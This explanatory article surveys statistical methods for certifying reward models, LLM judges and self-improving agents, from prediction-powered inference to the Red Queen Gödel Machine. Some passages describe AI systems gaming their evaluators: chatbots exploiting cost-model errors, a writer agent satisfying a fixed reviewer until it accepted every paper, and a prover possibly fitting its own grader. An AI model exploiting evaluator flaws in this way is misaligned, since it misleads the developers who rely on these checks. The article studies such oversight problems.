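Human raters and the cost model must use the same scale. Suppose raters score responses from −5 (clearly harmless) to +5 (clearly harmful) and are told that 0 is the limit of what is acceptable. The developers treat the cost model's score as a prediction of this rating. On 4,000 responses, the average model score is −0.30 with a standard error of 0.03, so the chatbot passes as before.

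They then draw a separate random sample of 400 responses and have people rate them. The human ratings are higher than the model's scores by 0.28 on average, with a standard error of 0.05. The corrected average is −0.30 + 0.28 = −0.02. Its standard error combines the two sources of error, √(0.03² + 0.05²) = 0.058, and the upper bound is

−0.02 + 1.645 × 0.058 = +0.08.

The chatbot now fails, but the audit hasn't shown that it is too harmful, since the best estimate is still slightly below zero. If the true average is −0.02, the developers would need about 6,800 audited responses to certify the chatbot, even with unlimited model scores.

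The cost model still reduces the number of human ratings needed. If its errors are unrelated to its scores, human ratings alone would need about 1,360 responses to reach the precision of this 400-response audit. But a poor cost model can make the estimate less precise than the ratings alone. If the model's scores were unrelated to the ratings, the standard error would be about 0.15, compared with 0.11 for the 400 ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the model's scores by a weight chosen from the data. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human ratings.

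For developers who retrain their cost model, the main advantage is that its zero point no longer matters. If retraining adds 0.40 to every score, the first part of the estimate rises by 0.40 and the second falls by 0.40, so the verdict stays the same. The certificate now covers the average human rating whichever cost model is used, though the choice of model affects the certificate's precision.

According to *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), the audit itself requires both samples to be independent draws from the same distribution, and the model to be independent of the data used for the estimate. The developers therefore can't reuse labels that trained the cost model or audit only conversations that users reported. They also can't use an audit of the old chatbot, because the new one may have learned to exploit errors that the old one never triggered.

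*PERRY* (2025) describes the estimate as normal in large samples, so the interval is also approximate. Rare, severe errors are the main danger. If the cost model misses a very harmful answer once in every 1,000 responses, a random audit of 400 responses has a 67% chance of including no such case. The correction will then be too small, and the audit will not reveal the problem.

### Tests that allow for a judge's mistakes

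Harm ratings are often pass-or-fail labels from a language model judge. Suppose developers want to certify that at most 10% of a chatbot's responses are unacceptable, and the judge flags 9% of 10,000 responses. According to human labels, the judge catches only 60% of unacceptable responses and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction for these errors, which puts the estimated failure rate at (9% − 2%)/(60% − 2%), or about 12%, above the 10% limit. Without the correction, the upper bound would be 9.5% and the chatbot would pass.

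Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn this correction into a test. They first convert the limit α on the true failure rate into a limit on the flagged rate:

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.

TPR is the share of unacceptable responses that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of acceptable ones that it wrongly flags. Here α′ is 2% + 58% × 10% = 7.8%. Both of the judge's rates are estimates, so the test lowers the limit further:

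cutoff = α′ − z × √[α′(1 − α′)/N + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀].

N is the number of responses the judge labels, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of unacceptable and acceptable responses in the human-labelled set, and z is 1.645 for δ = 5%. If people labelled 500 responses and found 50 unacceptable, the cutoff is 6.2%, well below the chatbot's 9%.

A flagged rate of 6.2% corresponds to an estimated failure rate of 7.3%, so the chatbot must look considerably better than the 10% limit in order to pass. The table compares this with the alternatives:

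| Evidence | Highest estimated failure rate that passes |
|---|---|
| 500 human labels, no judge | 7.8% |
| Judge that catches 60% of failures | 7.3% |
| The same judge, if its error rates were known exactly | 9.2% |
| Judge that catches 90% of failures | 8.5% |
| The same judge, if its error rates were known exactly | 9.4% |

With the weaker judge, the developers would do better to ignore its 10,000 verdicts and test the 500 human labels directly. Feng and colleagues derive the exact large-sample condition under which a judge helps. They also prove that a test with estimated error rates is always less likely to approve a good model than one with known rates. This gap narrows with more human labels but not with more verdicts from the judge.

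In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot responses, Feng and colleagues' test kept wrongful approvals at about the intended 5%. It usually approved fewer of the good models than versions of prediction-powered inference did. The researchers accept this because their method shows developers how the judge fails and whether a different judge would be better.

The paper's theorem limits the chance of wrongful approval to δ plus a term of unspecified size, which shrinks as the samples grow. This is weaker than the finite-sample validity the paper claims for its error control. The difference matters most when failures are rare. In a sample of 400 responses with a 1% failure rate, the estimate of the share of failures the judge catches is based on about four cases. The paper suggests exact binomial bounds for such situations.

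The correction must also be calibrated on responses from the chatbot being tested. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing one calibration set between models when the judge assesses some more accurately than others. Suppose the old chatbot's true failure rate is 9% and the new one's is 12%, but the new one's failures are more persuasive, so the judge catches only 40% of them. It flags 7.2% of the old chatbot's responses and 6.6% of the new one's. If the developers apply the old chatbot's correction to both, the estimated failure rates are 9.0% and 7.9%, and the worse chatbot looks better. Labeling a new set of responses from each chatbot prevents this, provided they are the same kinds of responses as in the test and the judge doesn't change over time.

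### How far human labels can serve as truth

All these corrections treat human labels as correct. Feng and colleagues warn that any bias in the labels becomes part of the certificate, and that subjective tasks, on which people disagree, remain an open problem for their method.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much experts disagree on one such task, judging proposals for AI safety research. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. A language model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

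Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68% for judgements made with strong confidence. This was measured against researchers from the other discussion pair, so persuasion within a pair didn't inflate the figure. The final benchmark keeps the 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points, with an estimated agreement of 77%. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs that allow a direct check by a single other researcher.

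These percentages overstate the problem in one way, because two people can disagree when only one of them is wrong. If every pair has a right answer and two experts each pick it independently with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 77% then implies that each is right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% implies about 62%. Experts who share a bias, such as a preference for familiar techniques, can agree more often than this formula predicts and still be wrong.

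Noisy labels are especially dangerous for "not worse" certificates. Under the same assumptions, they multiply any difference in accuracy between two reward models by 2q − 1, which makes improvements harder to prove and losses easier to miss. With q = 62%, a true loss of five percentage points looks like a loss of 1.2 points. A test with a tolerance of two points could then approve the worse model, and a larger sample would make approval more likely. With q = 87%, the same loss would look like 3.7 points, and the test would usually reject the model.

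Keeping only clear cases gives developers cleaner labels but narrows what the certificate covers. After discussion, the researchers made 353 comparisons between proposals for the same question. They were strongly confident in only 65, and fewer than 20 of those had a score gap of two points or more. A reward model certified on such clear cases could still be worse at the close decisions that make up most of the work.

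Transcripts of the discussions show that some of the disagreement was avoidable. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of it to one researcher misreading the proposal, 6% to confusing text and 9% to ignorance of earlier work. More time would probably help in these cases, since researchers had only 90 minutes for 15 proposals. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that neither they nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about whether a technique would generalise, and experiments could eventually settle those disagreements. But 21% came from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty, which more careful reading won't resolve.

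Language models can't yet replace the experts on this task. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, matched the benchmark's labels 60% of the time, and the others were within the range expected from guessing. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points. Two models that scored near chance, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Using such a judge in an audit would add almost nothing to the human labels.

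Low agreement with experts doesn't prove poor judgement, however. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) measured a related skill by having models and human experts design experiments for eight AI research problems, then scoring them on how much compute they needed to reach a given level of performance. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The two benchmarks test different tasks and models, so their results don't contradict each other. But an outcome measure can show that a model is better than the experts, whereas a model scored against expert labels loses points for disagreeing even when it is right.

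Where outcomes exist, they are a better basis for a certificate than human judgement, although some are human judgements in another form. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores models' research proposals by how closely they match what the same research communities published the following year. This rewards predicting researchers' choices, even if those choices were poor. Baig and colleagues see no alternative to human judgement for much safety research, such as work on the risks of future AI systems. A certificate for a model that judges such work can therefore guarantee only that the model agrees with a particular group of experts as often as its predecessor did.

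## How does the risk of error grow over many updates?

A certificate covers one replacement, but developers who refit a reward model every month replace it 12 times a year. Suppose no new model is better than the one in use, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly approving the new one. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false approval is 46% after 12 updates and 87% after 40.

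Losses can also build up even when every test result is correct. Suppose each certificate allows a loss of up to one percentage point in accuracy, and each new reward model is 0.9 points less accurate than the one it replaces. Every certificate is correct, but after ten replacements accuracy has fallen by nine points, for example from agreeing with the experts on 80% of pairs to agreeing on 71%.

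With more test data, models with these permitted losses are more likely to pass. If the old and new models disagree on 17% of pairs, a new model that is 0.9 points worse passes a test with 10,000 pairs only about 8% of the time. It passes a test with two million pairs 96% of the time, because the larger test has enough data to confirm that the loss is within the tolerance. To keep these losses from accumulating, developers have to compare each new model with earlier ones as well as the current one, or require a real improvement each time.

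### Gradual deterioration in medical software

In drug development, the build-up of permitted losses is called bio-creep. It can happen when researchers test each new drug against the previous one and show only that it is not much worse. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied whether the same thing would happen to medical software. At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed each update to a learned algorithm separately. It had proposed letting companies agree on an update procedure in advance and then release changes without further review, but it hadn't specified what test an update should pass.

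The researchers simulated software that detects a disease and measured its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it improved at least one measure and lowered neither by more than five points. In one simulation, the developer proposed updates over 200 time points. Each update was 2.5 points worse than the model in use on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Every update was acceptable on its own, but each consecutive pair lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

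One approval rule tested each update against the model in use at the 5% level. It approved about nine updates, and both measures fell from 79% to 72%.

Another rule tested each update against the original model. It prevented most of the decline in this simulation but failed in a second one, where the proposals improved for 15 time points and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Because a new model only had to match the original, the rule approved about 42 updates, and much of the earlier progress was lost. Both measures ended at 75%, compared with 80% under stricter rules.

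Feng and colleagues designed two such rules. Under both, a new model must pass a test against every model approved so far, from oldest to newest, and testing stops at the first failure. A bad model can be approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail, so testing against many models doesn't increase the chance of a false approval.

The simpler rule limits the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 consecutive time points to 0.2. It divides this allowance among the tests and reuses a test's share once the test is more than 15 time points old. The other rule limits the ratio of bad approvals to proven improvements, so proving an improvement increases the developer's allowance. In the first simulation, both rules approved about one update and kept both measures at about 78%. Neither rule made a bad approval in 50 runs of either simulation.

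This protection slowed down good updates. When every proposal was four points better than the model in use on both measures, average sensitivity over the run was 75.3% with the simpler rule, 75.7% with the ratio rule and 77.1% with the rule that tested only against the current model. The simpler rule's guarantee also covers only a limited period. Without that limit, the rule would use up its allowance and eventually approve almost nothing, a problem called alpha-death. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic rule in between.

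### When the data change

Both rules assume that the patients stay the same. In another simulation, the proposals were worse than the current model on average but looked better at certain times. The simpler rule approved some of them, and sensitivity ended at 63%, compared with 77% for the original model.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) presents a method for data that change over time. It combines several approval strategies, from approving everything to approving nothing, and gives more weight to those that have worked well so far. The software can also decline to make a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss. If no model's average loss changes by more than a set amount compared with the recent past, the expected loss, averaged over the whole period, is at most the loss for abstaining plus a margin chosen in advance.

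Feng tested the method on the records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients, using a model that predicted deaths in hospital and was retrained every quarter. The original model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years, although earlier methods treated keeping that model as the safe choice. Approving every update gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, but nobody could have known in advance that this would be safe. Feng's method had an average loss of about 0.08, with an abstention cost of 0.10.

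This guarantee limits the average loss, but it doesn't certify that any particular update is an improvement. The limit can also be loose; in Feng's simulations, the margin was 60% of the abstention cost. The method also needs correct labels for recent cases and a reasonable alternative to making a prediction. A reward model could abstain by passing a comparison to a person, but it would have to recalculate the value of doing so as the work changed.

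### Sharing one error budget

Developers can limit the chance of ever making a false approval by dividing a single δ among all their tests. Wu and colleagues do this in Statistical Gödel Machines, first posted in October 2025. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are very hard to find for learned models, so Wu and colleagues use statistical tests instead.

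The developers may use any earlier results to choose a candidate. Before seeing any test data, they freeze the candidate, the current model and the scoring rule, and reserve an error level α for the test. They then collect fresh paired evidence, such as the two models' choices on newly drawn pairs of responses. If the candidate passes, it becomes the current model. If it fails, the current model stays, but the developers can't reuse that error level for a later test.

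The levels must add up to no more than δ. One schedule gives the kth test

α_k = δ/[k(k + 1)].

With δ = 5%, the levels for the first three tests are 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the level for the tenth is 0.045%. The level for test k equals δ/k − δ/(k + 1), so most terms cancel when the levels are added, and the total after n tests is δ − δ/(n + 1). This total never exceeds δ, even if the tests continue forever.

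The theorem bounds the probability of ever adopting a candidate that isn't an improvement at δ. This holds because a candidate that is no better than the current model passes the kth test with probability at most α_k, whatever happened earlier. The probability of at least one such mistake is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, which is at most δ. The mistakes needn't be independent, but each test must be valid given everything the developers had seen when they chose the candidate.

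Because each test requires a real improvement, permitted losses can't build up either. With probability at least 1 − δ, every change raises performance. Wu and colleagues point out that this guarantee no longer holds if the tests allow some loss.

The result also requires the same measure of performance, or utility, throughout. Reward models could meet this condition if they were always measured by accuracy on expert labels, with the same kind of responses and the same instructions for the experts. But suppose developers judge chatbots with reward model A and later with reward model B. If chatbot Q beats chatbot P under A, and P beats Q under B, they could replace P with Q and then Q with P. Both certificates would be correct, but the developers would be using P again. Wu and colleagues therefore require a separate argument for any change to the evaluation target, rather than relying on a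 certificate issued under the old one.

The mix of test cases must also stay the same, which is a problem if the updates change it. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on this method for an agent that edits its own prompts and tools, and so affects the data it is later judged on. Sengupta writes that it is an open conjecture whether the guarantees still hold in this loop.

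In their image-classifier experiment, Wu and colleagues approved the new learning rate and then trained a second candidate from the approved model. The second candidate scored 0.43 points higher on the development data. In a fresh test on 25,000 images, it corrected 401 of the current model's errors but got 405 images wrong that the current model had classified correctly, so the test rejected it.

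This experiment had only two tests, so it provides little evidence about long sequences. Simulations with 2,000 runs of 40 rounds provide more. In four settings with a mixture of good, neutral and harmful candidates, testing each one at the 5% level led to at least one false approval in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs. A shared budget reduced this to between 0.15% and 0.20%. But nearly all the false approvals it prevented were of updates that made no difference, and it rejected more of the useful ones. When no candidate could gain more than 0.10, about 0.3 useful updates passed per run with the shared budget, compared with 1.3 with separate tests.

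### Tests that allow developers to stop at any time

Developers often want to check results as they come in and stop once the answer is clear. An ordinary confidence bound isn't valid when used this way. If they checked the t-based bound after every new pair and kept collecting pairs until the candidate passed, a candidate exactly as good as the current model would be certain to pass eventually.

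An anytime-valid test remains valid however often the developers look. The usual construction is a bet, like the one Wang used for logged conversations. Let X be 1 if the new reward model is right about a pair and the old one is wrong, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. A gambler starts with $1 and stakes a fraction λ of the current wealth on each pair, so that after n pairs the wealth is

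(1 + λX₁) × (1 + λX₂) × … × (1 + λX_n).

As in Wang's test, the new model passes if the wealth ever reaches 1/α, which is $20 when α is 5%. With λ = 0.2, each win multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and each loss by 0.8. After 60 wins and 35 losses, the gambler has about $22.90, which is enough to pass. With 60 wins and 36 losses, the gambler would have only about $18.30.

If the new model is no better, the bets don't make money on average. If many gamblers each start with $1 and stop when they reach $20, they will still have at most $1 each on average, so at most one in 20 of them can reach $20. This result, Ville's inequality, limits the chance of a false approval to 5%, no matter when testing stops. The gambler may also change λ between pairs, as long as each choice depends only on earlier results.

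The size of the bet affects how quickly a good model passes. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, every observation is either 1 or −1. With λ = 0.2 and a true gain of 0.25, the wealth typically grows by about 3% per pair and reaches $20 after about 100 pairs. With a true gain of 0.10, the wealth tends to shrink slightly, even though the candidate is better, because the losses from such large bets outweigh the wins. With λ = 0.1 and the same gain, it would typically reach $20 after about 600 pairs.

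Developers don't know the gain in advance, so they can split the first dollar among several values of λ and add up the results. The test is still valid, but the money bet on poorly chosen values is mostly wasted.

### What the guarantee costs

Each new test under a shared budget has a stricter level and so needs more data. For a test with a fixed sample size and differences between −1 and 1, Wu and colleagues show that a candidate with a true gain of μ passes with probability at least 1 − β if

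n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

Suppose a new reward model is two points more accurate than the old one, so μ is 0.02, and the developers want an 80% chance of approving it. A single test at α = 5% needs about 45,000 pairs, as in the earlier example with a two-point tolerance. The tenth test under the schedule above needs about 82,000, and the hundredth about 113,000. If the developers knew they would run exactly ten tests, they could run each one at α = 0.5%, and each would need about 64,000 pairs.

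If the models disagree on 17% of pairs and the experts judge only those, the single test needs about 7,600 judgements and the tenth about 13,900. The less cautious normal approximation again gives about 2,600 pairs for the single test, but 7,300 for the tenth. Sharing the error budget therefore nearly triples the number of pairs needed under this approximation, a larger relative increase than under the more cautious method.

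If the developers can't collect more data for later tests, those tests will rarely approve anything. In Wu and colleagues' simulated setting, with a true gain of 0.10 and at most 512 observations, a betting test approved the candidate 28.7% of the time at the 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time at the tenth test's level. A better test could help somewhat, but with that much data, no test can approve the candidate more than 14.6% of the time at the tenth test's level.

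Wu and colleagues also prove that approvals eventually stop if each test in this setting has a fixed limit on its data and the levels add up to a finite total. The proof allows so many approvals before then that the eventual stop has no practical importance, and the falling approval rate matters much sooner.

### Cheaper tests and looser error limits

Developers often produce several candidates at once. Testing each separately wastes effort, because the current model's results are the same in every comparison. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents BranchCert, which tests the whole batch together on a fixed set of tasks. It runs all the models through the tasks in the same random order and stops when it has found a candidate that meets the requirements or ruled out every candidate. It can also use results from earlier rounds to predict how each candidate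 will compare with the current model on each task, then bet only on the difference between the prediction and the actual result. A poor prediction slows the test but doesn't invalidate it.

One test of BranchCert used six sequences in which a language model rewrote its own instructions over eight rounds. Each round had eight candidates and 3,000 mathematics and general-knowledge tasks, so scoring everything would have taken 27,000 runs. A method that assumed the worst about every missing score needed 39.9% of those runs on average. BranchCert needed 23.2% without predictions and 19.4% with them. The error levels for the rounds added up to no more than 5%, and BranchCert made no mistakes in 384 replays. In 41 of the 48 rounds, it correctly concluded that no candidate met the requirements. A common shortcut that compares programs on three tasks of each kind accepted an unsuitable candidate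 in 57.8% of replays.

The guarantee covers only the scores on those tasks. On 500 new mathematics tasks per sequence, the final instructions scored 4.9 points higher than the original ones on average, so the improvements carried over. The requirements would still have allowed a gradual decline in general knowledge. Each accepted candidate could score up to two points lower than the program it replaced, so eight acceptances could have lowered the score by 16 points. In practice, no sequence had more than two accepted candidates, and general-knowledge scores rose slightly.

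Another way to approve more updates is to tolerate some mistakes. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) present TRUST, which limits the expected share of accepted updates that are harmful. They set the limit at 30% and counted an update as harmful if it lowered performance by ten points or more. Each accepted update makes the next test more lenient, because one mistake is a smaller share of many approvals than of a few. If the 30% is divided equally over 30 rounds, the first test has a significance level of 1%, and a test after four acceptances has a level of 5%. A language model then adjusts the levels in favour of promising candidates, but the guarantee doesn't depend on how accurately it identifies them.

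Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with other rules for updating AI agents on three benchmarks with two language models. One of the alternatives, PACE, uses a betting test and limits the chance of a false approval in each round separately. These are the averages over the six combinations, with five runs of each:

| Rule | What it limits | Final gain (points) | Accepted updates that were not improvements |
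|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | Nothing | 23.6 | 45.6% |
| PACE | Chance of a false approval in each round | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | Chance of any false approval | 2.8 | 0% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | Chance of any false approval | 0 | None accepted |
| TRUST | Share of accepted updates that are harmful | 24.8 | 2.8% |

The two Statistical Gödel Machines accepted only three updates in total, largely because the validation sets had only 200 examples. With so few, a Hoeffding test requires an observed gain of about 17 points at the 5% level, and about 28 points at the stricter level the earlier schedule sets for the tenth test. The betting tests can pass with smaller gains.

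The rule that accepted any higher score did almost as well as TRUST in the end, and the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. But its performance fell further from earlier peaks along the way, by an average of 8.5 points in the worst combination, compared with at most 0.3 points for TRUST.

TRUST's guarantee is much weaker than these results. Its theorem would allow a series of updates that each lost nine points, since none would count as harmful. A catastrophic update also counts the same as one just over the limit. This may be acceptable for an experimental agent whose developers can easily go back to an earlier version. A reward model is harder to undo once a chatbot has been trained on it, so a limit on the chance of any false approval is more appropriate, despite its drawbacks.

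### Reusing the same test data

Most of these guarantees require fresh evidence for each test, but expert labels are expensive. Developers may therefore want to test every new reward model on an anchor set, which is a fixed set of items with trusted labels. These tests become less reliable once earlier results influence the choice of later candidates.

Suppose a reward model is right on 70% of pairs, and the developers try a series of small changes that don't affect its true accuracy. Each change reverses its choice on about 20 of the 1,000 pairs in the anchor set. By chance, some changes raise the score and others lower it. If the developers keep only those that raise it, the score will be nearly three points too high after 20 attempts, although the model hasn't improved. Stricter error levels alone don't solve this, because the model is now fitted to the anchor set and its score there no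 longer estimates its accuracy on new pairs.

The simplest remedy is to collect new labels for every test. Feng and colleagues do this by testing each medical model only on patients seen after the developers have finalized it.

A cheaper option is to keep a large pool of labelled items and test each candidate on a new random sample from it, drawn after the candidate is frozen. Wu and colleagues prove that such a test is valid even if some items have appeared in earlier tests. But the guarantee covers only accuracy on the pool. If candidates gradually overfit the pool, their accuracy there can keep rising without improving on new items.

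Developers can also limit what they learn from each test. The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, adds noise to the test results and reveals them only when they clearly differ from results on the training data. A related method for machine learning competitions reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. Both methods make it harder to fit a model to the test set by trial and error. Feng and colleagues note that such methods can't evaluate an update that uses a new kind of measurement, because the old test data don't include it.

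TRUST instead raises the passing mark according to how likely each item is to have appeared in an earlier test. In the main experiments, the full correction was equivalent to two points of performance. On one benchmark, 23% of the updates accepted without the correction were not improvements. This fell to 10% with the correction and to zero with a correction three times as large, but the largest correction also reduced the final gain. The theorem holds only if the correction is at least as large as the true bias from reusing test items, and Gao and colleagues have no method for estimating that bias from the data.

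## Can an evaluator be replaced without losing the guarantee?

A shared error budget covers a long series of updates only if the developers measure performance the same way throughout. Developers who also want to improve the evaluator can divide the work into periods, keep one evaluator fixed during each period, and discard its scores when they replace it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes a system that does this.

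The system improves AI agents by rewriting their prompts and code, without retraining the language model behind them. Each version contains an agent that does a task, such as writing papers, and an evaluator for that task, such as a paper reviewer. Another agent edits existing versions to create new ones.

### Replacing the evaluator between epochs

At the start of each period, or epoch, the system freezes one evaluator, which passes or fails everything the task agents produce. Meanwhile, the editing creates new evaluators, and the system tests these challengers on an anchor set. For paper reviewers, the anchor set is 100 papers with known decisions, 50 accepted and 50 rejected. At the end of the epoch, the best challenger replaces the current evaluator if it scores higher on the anchor set, and the current evaluator stays if they tie.

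The score is a cautious estimate of accuracy: the 5th percentile of a probability distribution for the evaluator's accuracy, based on its results so far. An evaluator that is right on 80 of 100 papers scores about 0.73, while one that is right on 9 of 10 scores 0.64. This makes it harder for a challenger to win through a few lucky results, but it also favours evaluators that have been tested more often. An evaluator that is right on 40 of 50 papers scores 0.69, so it would lose to the one tested on 100, although both are right 80% of the time.

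After replacing an evaluator, the system deletes every record that depended on the old one. Suppose the old reviewer accepted 30 of one writer's 40 papers, and a stricter new reviewer accepts 12 of another writer's 40. If the system kept both records, the first writer would look much better, even though the new reviewer might have accepted only five of the first writer's papers. The system keeps the papers, and the new reviewer judges them if the search returns to that writer. It also keeps results that never depended on the reviewer, such as whether a program passed its tests.

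In a version without deletion, the ranking of the agents barely changed after a replacement, so the new evaluator had little influence on the search. Judging old work again takes effort, but the system considers a replacement only when the total number of evaluations doubles, which keeps the repeated work to at most twice that total.

### Results for coding, papers and proofs

Iacob and colleagues compared their Red Queen system with a similar search that keeps its evaluators fixed. For coding, the fixed search uses only program tests, while the Red Queen system adds a code reviewer that evolves.

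| Task and measure | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen system | Other comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE coding, share of 28 new tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% | 68.8% (GPT-6 Astra, the underlying model, with standard software) |
| Polyglot coding, share of 166 new tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% | – |
| Papers accepted by four automated reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% | – |
| Proofs, average mark out of 7 from three automated graders | 3.73 | 4.33 | 4.07 (a prover designed by people) |

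The differences in coding are small. On DeepSWE, the two systems solved 23 and 21 tasks, and on Polyglot they differed by three tasks. Each figure comes from a single search, so chance could explain both differences.

It is also unclear how much the code reviewers contributed on DeepSWE. The system replaced its reviewer 11 times, but only three times before it found its best coder. The reviewers before the last one accepted at least 82% of the patches that failed the tests, so their verdicts gave the search almost no information. The last reviewer accepted 21% of failing patches but also rejected most of the working ones. The improvement may have come from the editing itself, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected both the coder and the reviewer.

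The gain in paper writing is much larger. One of the four reviewers on the panel came from the same search as the winning writer, but the acceptance rates are still 44% and 26% without that reviewer. The Red Queen search for this writer used about five times as many tokens as the fixed search. With roughly equal token use, its best writer had an acceptance rate of 38.8%.

The proof results are less convincing. The version with the best average score across proving and grading earned 3.73 for its proofs, the same as the baseline. The specialist prover, selected for proving alone, scored 4.33, but one of the three graders had evolved alongside it. The other two gave it an average of 4.03, compared with 4.08 for the human-designed prover.

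These graders disagreed about the specialist prover. All three gave full marks to 11 of the 20 proofs by the human-designed prover, and to nine of the baseline's. For the specialist prover, the two independent graders gave full marks to eight and nine proofs, while its own grader did so for 12. That grader matched human marks better than the others in a separate test, so it may have recognised correct proofs that they rejected. Or the prover may have learned to write proofs that this grader accepts. Human experts would have to mark the proofs to settle the question.

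### A reviewer that favoured AI-written papers

The reviewer that evolved in the fixed search had the highest accuracy on new human-written papers, at 88%. It accepted 45% of those papers, but 64% of the papers by the baseline's writer and 86% of those by the best Red Queen writer. The anchor set couldn't reveal this bias because it contained only human-written papers.

To correct the bias, Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. A reviewer's score became

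½ × (accuracy on papers that deserve acceptance) + ¼ × (accuracy on papers that deserve rejection) + ¼ × (share of the AI-written papers rejected).

The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human-written papers and 29% to 31% of papers by the Red Queen writers. Its accuracy on human-written papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the system's reviewers before the correction.

Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and no human reviewers checked this. The new score also rewards a reviewer for rejecting every collected paper, including any that deserved acceptance. The experiment therefore shows that developers can change how strict a reviewer is towards AI-written papers, but not that they found the right level.

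Keeping the reviewer fixed also caused a problem in a separate experiment with a weaker language model. The writer learned to satisfy the reviewer so well that the reviewer accepted all 75 of its papers.

### How much accuracy can replacements lose?

If the system tests every evaluator on the whole anchor set and compares their exact accuracy, each replacement raises accuracy on that set. With 100 equally weighted items, there can be at most 100 replacements, because each new evaluator must get at least one more item right than the one it replaces.

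Usually the system has only estimates of each evaluator's accuracy on the whole anchor set. Iacob and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within η of the true accuracy, one replacement can lower accuracy by at most 2η. For example, suppose η is 0.03. The current evaluator has an accuracy of 0.80 and an estimate of 0.77, while a challenger has an accuracy of 0.75 and an estimate of 0.78. The system chooses the challenger because its estimate is higher, and accuracy falls by 0.05, which is within the limit of 0.06.

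Over many replacements, the total loss depends on whether the estimates stay the same. If the system keeps them, the next challenger must have an estimate above 0.78, so its accuracy must be above 0.75. In general, each replacement raises the estimate, so after k replacements

Q(e_k) ≥ b(e_k) − η ≥ b(e₀) − η ≥ Q(e₀) − 2η.

The total loss is never more than 2η, however many replacements there are.

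But if the system estimates the scores afresh at each checkpoint, it might estimate the accuracy of the 0.75 evaluator as 0.72 and replace it with a challenger whose accuracy is 0.70 but is estimated as 0.73. Ten such replacements in a row would lower accuracy from 0.80 to 0.30, although every estimate was within 0.03 of the truth. Permitted losses build up in the same way in medical software.

Keeping the same estimates prevents the build-up only if they are accurate for every evaluator that competes, now or later. This is hard to achieve when developers care about accuracy on new items. With 100 anchor items and 1,000 evaluators chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives η = 0.23 at the 5% level, so the guarantee would allow a loss of 0.46. With 10,000 items, η would be 0.023.

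The Red Queen system doesn't choose its evaluators in advance, because earlier scores influence which versions it edits. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, the error can then grow in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of models tested and n the number of items. For models chosen in advance, it grows at most in proportion to √(log k/n). Going from 10 models to 1,000 would multiply the first expression by 10 and the second by only about 1.7. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) notes that cross-validation and the bootstrap don't solve this problem.

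Developers can avoid both difficulties by testing each challenger on fresh labels under a shared error budget, as in a Statistical Gödel Machine. The Red Queen system has no such test and picks the highest score, so a challenger that is no better can win by chance. The system's theorem also doesn't give a probability that the estimates are within η.

The correction for AI-written papers also weakens the guarantee, because the collection of papers changes after each replacement, which changes the score. Iacob and colleagues also subtract the largest resulting change in any evaluator's score from the guarantee. This change can be as large as 0.25, because the AI-written papers count for a quarter of the score. Suppose the current reviewer accepts 90% of the papers that deserve acceptance but rejects none of the AI-written ones. A challenger that rejects all of the AI-written papers could replace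 it while accepting only 41% of the deserving papers, if the two reviewers did equally well on the rest.

### What remains certified for writers and provers

The guarantee covers the evaluators, which have an anchor set with known answers. Coders face the same program tests in every epoch, so the system can identify the best coder overall. Writers and provers have no fixed measure. Their scores come from the current epoch's reviewer or grader, so the system can identify only the best writer or prover within that epoch.

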